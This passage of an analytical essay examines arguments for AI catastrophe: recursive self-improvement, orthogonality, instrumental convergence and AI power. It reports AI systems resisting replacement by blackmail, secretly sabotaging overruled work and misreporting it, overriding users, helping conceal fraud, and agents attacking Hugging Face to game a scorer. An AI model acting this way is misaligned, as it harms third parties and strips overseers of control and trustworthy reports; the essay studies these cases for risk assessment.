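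One way to estimate r is to let A stand for efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress, though usually by less than a factor of two because they duplicate each other's work. Progress also becomes harder as the easiest ideas run out. If doubling the researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, but harder ideas cut that speed to three quarters of what it would have been, A's percentage growth rate is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, and r is above 1. If harder ideas cut the speed to 0.6 instead, the growth rate is multiplied by 0.9 and growth slows.

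If the number of human researchers were fixed, there would be no extra staff to help, so harder ideas would always slow growth. An explosion is possible in this model because people are replaced by machines that multiply as they improve. Ord notes that the model describes AI that gets cheaper but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

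### The time each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help develop its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*, and it changes what growth is possible.

Suppose that capability doubles in every round and that each round takes two years. Capability then grows exponentially, reaching 32 times its starting level after ten years and 1,024 times after twenty. Larger improvements would make growth faster but could never make it infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. If each round squared the system's capability, from 2 to 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536, growth would far outpace any exponential, but capability would still be finite after the five rounds that fit into ten years.

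In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that design faster chips and then run on them, so that each round of improvement takes half as long as the last. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the third takes half a year. However many rounds follow, the total never exceeds four years. The tenth round ends about a day and a half before the four-year mark, with capability at 1,024 times its starting level and infinitely many rounds still to come. The twentieth round would last two minutes and the thirtieth about a tenth of a second. Nobody could design and manufacture a chip that quickly, so the rounds would have to stop getting shorter long before then.

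Ord proves that capability reaches infinity on a definite date only if all the rounds of self-improvement together take a finite time and capability rises without limit from round to round. If the total time is finite, even a small fixed gain in each round is enough. If the rounds have a minimum length, no gain is enough. He thinks a minimum is very likely. Some kinds of improvement, such as changes to the software around a model, take only seconds per round, but he expects their benefits to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

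A minimum length would still allow very rapid progress. If capability doubled every month, it would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord thinks the following sequence is plausible:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
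4. Capability approaches one of the ceilings that apply to it, and growth slows to a plateau.

This sequence assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor until the ceiling is near. If the gains shrink from the start, as in the example of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the plateau comes early and may be low. But AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

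### Harder ideas and borrowed culture

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion have given far too little evidence for such a strong claim. Growth would have to keep accelerating until machines were vastly more intelligent than people, and he sees several reasons why it would not. Good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and computers need energy and materials. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and they expect growth in any finite system to follow an S-shaped curve. They also say nobody knows when growth would start to slow in AI research, because its automation has only just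 started.

Ord weakens Thorstad's chess example by pointing out that a steady gain on the Elo scale is an exponential gain on another natural scale, the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Each 200-point gain roughly triples those odds. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord's point does not meet Thorstad's demand for evidence, though, because someone still has to show that better machines make research faster.

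There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress continued because companies kept hiring. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that automation could overcome this problem because discoveries in one field of research help others and higher economic output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This result counters the claim that the growing difficulty of finding ideas must always outweigh the gains from automation. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it assumes full automation of software research, which is itself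 disputed.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, argued against the idea of a mind that improves itself. He wrote that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not survive for long, and most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations left them. No single person has designed a mind greater than a human one, and he argued that a single machine would be no more likely to succeed. Civilisation as a whole does improve itself, he wrote, but this has not led to an intelligence explosion.

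Chollet's argument is convincing against a program that rewrites itself in isolation. It is less convincing against language models, because they start with much of human culture in their training data, and their developers can connect them to computers and laboratories. Many copies of a model could also build up a culture of their own by recording methods and passing them on. But if he is right, their progress will still depend on what they can learn from their surroundings, which may limit how fast they improve.

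### Computing for experiments and people to check the work

AIs doing research would need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run their experiments. They might choose better experiments or run smaller ones. But there is evidence that many recent improvements mainly help large models, and small experiments could miss these.

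Nobody knows how serious this shortage of computing would be. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for it, but their results were inconclusive. Better AI would also earn companies more money to spend on chips, though this loop is slower because it requires building factories and power stations.

A related problem arises if AI can speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model has two necessary stages of equal cost, and that AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until someone improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*. They expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and to help less with the basic design of models.

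Checking is even harder when the work is better than the graders could produce themselves. If a developer rewards a model for research that impresses people, the model may learn to impress people rather than to do good research. Experts are unreliable even when they judge ordinary papers written by humans. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the review.

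People who expect fast improvement can reply that checking is often easier than inventing. A computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found, and a company can test a new training method by training a model with it. This argument is strong for mathematics and much programming. It only partly works for AI research, because each test takes time and computing power, and a high score on today's tests may not mean that the model is better at anything else. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

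Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the wider economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones. A company's systems could keep getting better at making AI training efficient while improving much more slowly at medicine or management. Some of the progress might carry over to other fields, for example if a system trying to raise its test scores discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

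### What AI companies report about their own research

AI systems already help to build AI systems, so whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on how the term is defined. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that some people use it for any feedback of this kind, while others reserve it for fully automatic improvement or for growth faster than exponential. It is more useful to ask how much the feedback speeds up progress.

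Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which have the best access to the facts but also an interest in how capable their products seem.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports scores on CORE-Bench, a public test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal Anthropic figures showing that the number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite the company's comparison of research decisions by its models and by human researchers, in which Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models from 2025.

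More code does not necessarily mean more progress, since some of it may be unnecessary or need correcting later. Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate, but the company has reported no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress. These figures are compatible because a project speeds up by much less than four times if engineers write code four times as fast but spend most of the project waiting for experiments or deciding what to try.

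OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is evidence that its researchers find the models useful, but it measures the computing used for research rather than the results. OpenAI also advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the company's 81-page system card, the technical report that accompanies a model.

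In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) bases his argument on the length of tasks that models can complete. In 2022, the best models could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and by early 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours. Clark observes that much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a few hours, which would put it within the models' reach. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are worth doing and notice when a whole approach has failed.

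### AI-written research

Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of judgment. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers, by different teams, that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web. The teams then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

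The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like those of the human teams, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, many of which the human reviewers also found later, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

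Two papers are limited evidence. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The software that ran the agent may also have limited its performance, though the researchers saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. Stronger models have appeared since. Still, the failures were in the part of research that automatic tests don't measure. Other agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model, where a program can measure every improvement. This contrast fits the distinction between narrow and broad abilities.

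### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to put a number on the feedback. They measure capability with Epoch AI's combined benchmark index and ask what happens if the efficiency of AI algorithms rises by 1%:

1. The extra efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
2. The more capable model makes researchers more productive. Call the increase g per cent for each point on the index.
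3. In the long run, 1% more research effort raises efficiency by about another 1%.

The loop sustains an acceleration if it returns a larger gain than it started with. This requires 0.065 × g to be greater than 1, so g must be above about 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. If the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported came from those 16 points, g is about 9% a point. An initial gain of 1% would then return only about 0.6% the first time round the loop and 0.35% the second, so the acceleration would fade. The engineers' productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

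Both numbers are very uncertain. The threshold is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over the same 16 points is only about 4% per point. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

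The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. Early language models were no use to researchers, so even a large improvement in them did nothing for research. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return to each additional point is still rising. If so, the loop could cross the threshold soon, though shortages of computing or data could weaken the loop again.

Better measurements would help, but Ord shows that they could not settle how far self-improvement will go. Whether growth explodes depends on returns at every later level of capability, including levels no system has reached. A loop that is weak today might strengthen once machines can choose their own experiments, and one that looks explosive for a year might stall at the first task machines cannot speed up.

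## Whether a machine without evolved drives would do harm

Machines could improve a great deal and still be harmless, so the argument needs a fifth premise, that capable AI systems might act harmfully in pursuit of their own goals or their users'. Those who dispute this premise argue that machines have no urge to survive or dominate because they did not evolve by natural selection. Those who defend it argue that, for the same reason, machines have no sympathy or conscience.

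### The argument from missing drives

Pinker has argued for years that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting human psychology onto intelligence. In his view, intelligence and ambition often go together in people because both evolved in animals that competed with one another, but being able to solve problems does not mean wanting to conquer anyone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the instinct for self-preservation comes from natural selection and that intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate.

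Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the difference back to what keeps a living thing alive:

1. An organism must constantly rebuild itself from food and other resources, and it dies if this process stops.
2. Natural selection has therefore given animals many mechanisms that steer them towards survival. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it.
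3. Resources are scarce, so selection also favoured animals that took them from rivals. Human competition for wealth, power and status has the same origin.
4. An AI system does not maintain itself. The staff of a data centre keep the electricity on, and if it fails, the program simply stops.
5. People select AI systems for their usefulness, which favours systems that please their users.

Heylighen concludes there is no reason to expect AI to want to enslave or exterminate people. He worries more that AI is too agreeable, and cites cases in which chatbots encouraged users' paranoia or suicidal thoughts.

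This is a good argument against expecting the machines of science fiction, which hate people or want to rule them for its own sake. It is weaker as a general reassurance, because harmful behaviour can have causes other than evolved drives. The argument's last step also assumes that training rewards usefulness, but training rewards whatever scores well. Heylighen himself describes systems that exploit loopholes in a score without doing what their designers intended.

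Evolution also gave people restraints. Parents care for their children, most people feel some sympathy for strangers, and someone who cheats his neighbours may feel ashamed even if nobody finds out. A machine without evolved ambition would not inherit these restraints either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2008 that an AI could destroy people without hating them if it had another use for the matter they are made of.

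A machine's lack of evolved drives does not establish whether it would do harm, because its behaviour depends on what its developers and training put in place of those drives.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosophical version of this point is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. A machine's goal here means the outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about in varied circumstances, whether or not the machine feels anything. The reasoning has three steps:

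1. Intelligence is skill at predicting events and finding effective means to an end.
2. This skill does not determine which ends to pursue. A chemist who understands a poison can use the same knowledge to kill or to find an antidote.
3. For nearly any goal, then, there could be a very intelligent system that pursues it.

Pinker also separates intelligence from goals when he argues that intelligence does not bring ambition. By the same reasoning, it does not bring kindness either. He and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether engineers will succeed in giving machines safe goals. The thesis cannot settle this, because it is only about which systems are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

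Some philosophers reject the separation of intelligence from morality. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the argument for risk conflicts with a tradition going back to Immanuel Kant, which holds that a more rational being would better understand morality and be better able to act on it. The usual reply is that people can understand a moral rule without following it, as a swindler understands trust and abuses it. A Kantian can say that the swindler isn't fully rational. But then "rational" means more than being good at prediction and planning, and those two skills would be enough to make a machine dangerous.

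Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for danger is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass people concerns *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is only the ability to find means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could question the value of making paperclips, and might stop.

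The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the original argument against its critics. A system needs a standard for judging its goals, and if training supplied both the goals and the standard, reflection may only confirm the goals. Parents can think hard about why they love their children and still love them. The remaining disagreement is about whether a system that never questioned its goals could still plan well enough to outwit people. If it could, the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, and the ambiguity does not weaken it.

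### The robot that fetches coffee

A machine with a harmless goal can still have reason to do harmful things. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any system that pursues a goal efficiently will develop certain subgoals that nobody programmed in. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four: becoming more efficient, protecting its goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same subgoals. His list also includes better thinking and better technology.

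Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody switches it off. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this on the way, and that the robot would otherwise succeed. If it can disable its off switch without otherwise affecting the task, doing so raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%. A machine that always picks the action most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or survival instinct.

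The conclusion is also fragile. If disabling the switch took so long that the chance of success fell by two percentage points, the robot would leave the switch alone. LeCun replied to Russell in 2019 that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Russell worries that designers cannot list in advance everything a machine should avoid.

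He and his colleagues proposed instead that machines should be uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot calculates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of +2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. But if the owner knows which is true and can switch the robot off, letting her decide has an expected value of +6, so the robot has a reason not to disable the switch. That reason becomes weaker if she often makes mistakes, and disappears if the robot is certain what she wants.

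### What the power-seeking arguments leave out

To get from the coffee robot to a serious danger, the argument needs all of the following:

- The system pursues a goal that depends on future events.
- More resources, or staying switched on, would make success more likely.
- The system can work this out.
- No cost or competing goal outweighs the benefit.
- What the system does to get these means seriously harms people.

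Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals would give a machine reason to keep its options open. Suppose a machine can either accept being switched off or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes. If its preferences among the four are random, it will rank being switched off first only a quarter of the time, and otherwise it has reason to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

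Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that power-seeking theorems fall well short of showing that AI is likely to disempower humanity. Developers do not choose a system's goals at random from all possible goals. And preferring three options to one in a small mathematical model is very different from overthrowing a government to keep one's options open.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined how a rational agent would choose if its goals were random. He found that it would tend to favour some of the means on Bostrom's list, such as protecting its present goals, and options that leave more choices for later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or to preserve itself as such, and concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the prediction of a catastrophe.

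*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the incentive to avoid human interference can be derived from premises about a system's continued existence, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that this argument doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and so "yields an incentive, not a prediction". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related objection that, although self-preservation may be useful for many goals in many situations, the argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that systems would pursue it even when doing so would destroy humanity. That claim needs its own evidence.

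The coffee robot's reasoning still holds, but these criticisms show that only by studying actual systems can we learn how much pressure instrumental convergence puts on their behaviour.

### Values learned from text

Heylighen believes the facts about language models are reassuring. Most published writing condemns murder and theft, so a model that learns to continue human text will usually continue it in morally acceptable ways. Heylighen says a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never propose using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes this a plausible next step. Each step in its plan has to fit many human values as well as the final goal.

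He also argues that an intelligence without such values could not work. It would face the *frame problem*, the difficulty of deciding which of countless facts and consequences matter. Even a single question has far too many possible 500-word answers to compare. Animals and language models avoid this problem by attending only to what they have learned from experience is important. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to examine every possible obstacle, from termites to meteorites, and would never finish.

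The frame problem is a serious obstacle to a perfect optimiser, but a system doesn't have to be perfect to be dangerous. A burglar doesn't list everything that might go wrong before he breaks in. AlphaGo Zero learned which moves deserved attention while pursuing the single goal of winning, without learning any human values. Heylighen can rightly answer that Go is far simpler than the world, but the example still shows that a fact can be relevant because it bears on a very narrow goal.

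Heylighen's claim about absorbed values is stronger, and it implies that today's methods are unlikely to produce a single-minded paperclip machine. But people have also written a great deal about crime, revenge and machines that turn on their makers. Heylighen accepts that a model might act unethically even for a well-meaning user, for example by using incriminating evidence about the boss to try to save the user's job. He expects safety training to prevent obvious cases like this, and researchers have tested a very similar one.

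### The blackmail tests of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called *agentic misalignment*, in which AI agents act against the organisation they work for. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. A model with access to a fictional company's emails learns that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Its only real options are to accept replacement or blackmail the engineer.

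Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The Decoder reports that nobody had told the model in this scenario to act maliciously. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

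The obvious criticism is that Anthropic's researchers built the scenarios to produce this behaviour. They said themselves that they had forced a choice between failure and harm, that real situations usually offer better alternatives, and that the emergency scenario was "extremely contrived". A blackmail rate of 96% is therefore very weak evidence of how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone, but it does refute the idea that a system without a survival instinct would never act to prevent its own replacement.

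Anthropic later investigated the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour largely to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered tool-using agents. They think that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in such a story would act. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

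In one test, training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This supports Heylighen's claim that models acquire values from their training text, but they can also acquire the values of fictional villains. Whether a model does harm may depend more on what it has learned about machines than on what it has learned about murder.

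Examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when they included ethical reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 cases in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. With ethical reasons added, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own dilemmas, worked about as well as the best of these methods.

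According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on the misalignment tests, though Anthropic does not consider the problem solved. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that newer models never carried out the blackmail or espionage in 48 runs of two of the original scenarios, but adds that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. This caution is sensible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved in situations unlike those in its training.

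### New tests in 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such situations. In one, an AI agent works on a fictional research project whose leaders plan to remove a model's ability to report on itself. The agent has objected out of concern for the model's welfare, and the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the procedure ineffective, reported that it had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked it directly.

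Twelve models each went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs and openly interfered in another eight. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team.

These rates do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that the situation might be a test. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test does not clearly explain its behavior.

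The agent in the blackmail scenario faced a threat to its own position, but the agent here acted on a moral objection, the sort of value Heylighen expects models to learn from people. Human values can therefore also lead a system to deceive the people it works for if it puts its own judgment above theirs.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments to test how well they could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. They gained access to private records before Hugging Face shut them out.

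OpenAI then let outside investigators examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score by cheating. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and hoped to learn from Hugging Face how to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not running this check, so a simpler cheat the agents had already found would have been enough.

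The investigators looked at the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 getting shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 helping other agents. An AI system sorted the reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern.

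These reasons fit instrumental convergence much better than a wish to rule or destroy people, since the agents sought access and resources that they thought would help with their tasks. Self-preservation played a smaller part than the theory might suggest. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This also makes sense if survival is only a means to an end, because an agent that expects to fail has little to gain from continuing.

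Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher because it considered this manipulative. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, then concluded, "We should continue." A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

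This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's confidence that models trained on human writing will reject unethical steps. He could fairly reply that the agents' aims came from the tasks people had given them, as his theory predicts. But that did not protect Hugging Face, because an agent can pursue a user's goal by means the user never wanted.

The setting limits what we can infer. OpenAI had told the agents to break into software, though not this company's, and the impossible tasks gave them a strong reason to cheat. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the main model was unreleased and that OpenAI called it "highly persistent", while the public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also set the period the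 investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report.

Even so, the main criticism of the earlier tests does not apply to this incident. Nobody had designed it to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the victim was real. The harm fell far short of a disaster, but Wiener had warned about its cause, a machine that pursues its assigned purpose in a way its makers did not intend.

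### Harm that needs no machine goals

Misuse alone could make the fifth premise true, because people have the evolved drives that machines lack. Heylighen, who dismisses the danger of a machine uprising, accepts that terrorists, criminals and hackers may use AI, and that people can get around the training meant to prevent this.

Lynch and colleagues also tested this. In one scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an AI agent to help him close it down. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then wrote a reply that left out a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder, and removed the payment from a file. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, the same model identified the problem and refused to send the figure.

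Developers cannot solve this just by making systems more obedient. A system that always obeys will not resist its owner, but it will also help a criminal. In a third run, GPT-5.5 discovered the fraud and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Many people would approve of that decision, but the system overrode its user on its own judgment, as Gemini did when it sabotaged the research project.

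## Whether greater intelligence brings the power to do serious harm

An AI agent that deceives its user or helps a criminal does serious harm only if its actions have large effects. The sixth premise is that capable systems would have the power to cause such effects. Defenders of this premise think a sufficiently intelligent system could obtain whatever else it needed. Critics reply that power depends mostly on things outside the machine, such as money, laws and other people's cooperation, and that greater intelligence does not automatically provide them.

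### Human power over other animals

Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that people and their livestock make up about 96% of the weight of all mammals on Earth. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends more on people than on themselves. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes humans' dominant position to a fairly small advantage in brains, and argues that machines with a similar advantage over people could end up in a similar position.

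He also describes how the advantage might turn into power. A superintelligence could plan better than its opponents, persuade people to help it, break into computers, and invent new technology. These abilities support one another. For example, stolen money can pay for more computing, and a persuaded person can do physical work that a program cannot. A system that starts with only one of these abilities might therefore use it to acquire the others.

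Large numbers of copies would add to this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, even without further breakthroughs in what the best models can do. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect this to make today's most expensive achievements widely available, such as moving a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, or finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

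They see an important exception where people compete, as in attacking and defending computer networks. Both sides can buy more computing as it gets cheaper, and each may need the newest models to keep up with the other. Cheap intelligence gives either side much less power over the other when both have it.

### Culture, numbers and bodies

The comparison with animals overstates how much of human power comes from individual brains. People with brains like ours have existed for at least 200,000 years, and for most of that time they lived in small groups and had little effect on the planet. Their power grew as they accumulated knowledge and their population increased.

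In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning by watching someone else. Even clever adults can be helpless without what others have learned. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, partly because they did not know how to prepare the local food safely. Aboriginal people had lived in that country for thousands of years.

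Groups of equally intelligent people have also differed enormously in power. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. The Spaniards had steel weapons and horses, and local allies later joined them. An epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the empire.

These facts do not all count against the sixth premise. Language models learn from a great deal of written culture and can be copied in large numbers within minutes, so machines would not need 200,000 years to catch up. But they lack bodies and depend on people for electricity and repairs. People also design them, test them before release and own the buildings that house them, whereas chimpanzees never had such control over human beings. The analogy makes it believable that a more capable group could come to dominate a less capable one, but it is weak evidence that machines would dominate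 the people who build and run them.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

The best-known case against the sixth premise is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that discussions of danger should be about power instead of intelligence. People became far more powerful through tools, with no change in their biology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who are using AI, rather than with unaided people.

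Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long chain of causes between a more capable model and its effects on society:

1. Researchers develop a new ability.
2. Companies turn it into a product that works reliably enough to sell.
3. People learn how to use the product.
4. Organisations and laws change to make full use of it.

Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and better models remove few of them. American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are well known. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor cites the continuing demand for radiologists and argues that a capable system gains real power only through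 the choices of people and institutions.

Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that adoption is slow, but they add that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. One product change removed a barrier that had lasted most of a year. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects profit and the rivalry between the United States and China to remove other barriers.

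A more serious problem with relying on slow adoption is that it protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A hospital may take years to trust an AI system with its patients, but a thief can use one without anyone's approval. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that attacked it in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have AI too, and that keeping control of AI systems does not seem particularly hard. The attack makes the second claim less convincing, since OpenAI had meant to keep those agents isolated.

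Kapoor's later work gives their position some support. He helped run the 2026 test in which AI agents did all the engineering for two research projects but made little progress on the research itself. He and his co-author also accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### The margin in forecasting

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test, because they expect slow effects even if models improve quickly. But they did make two concrete predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think expert forecasters are already close to the best that the available information allows, so AI has little room to do better.

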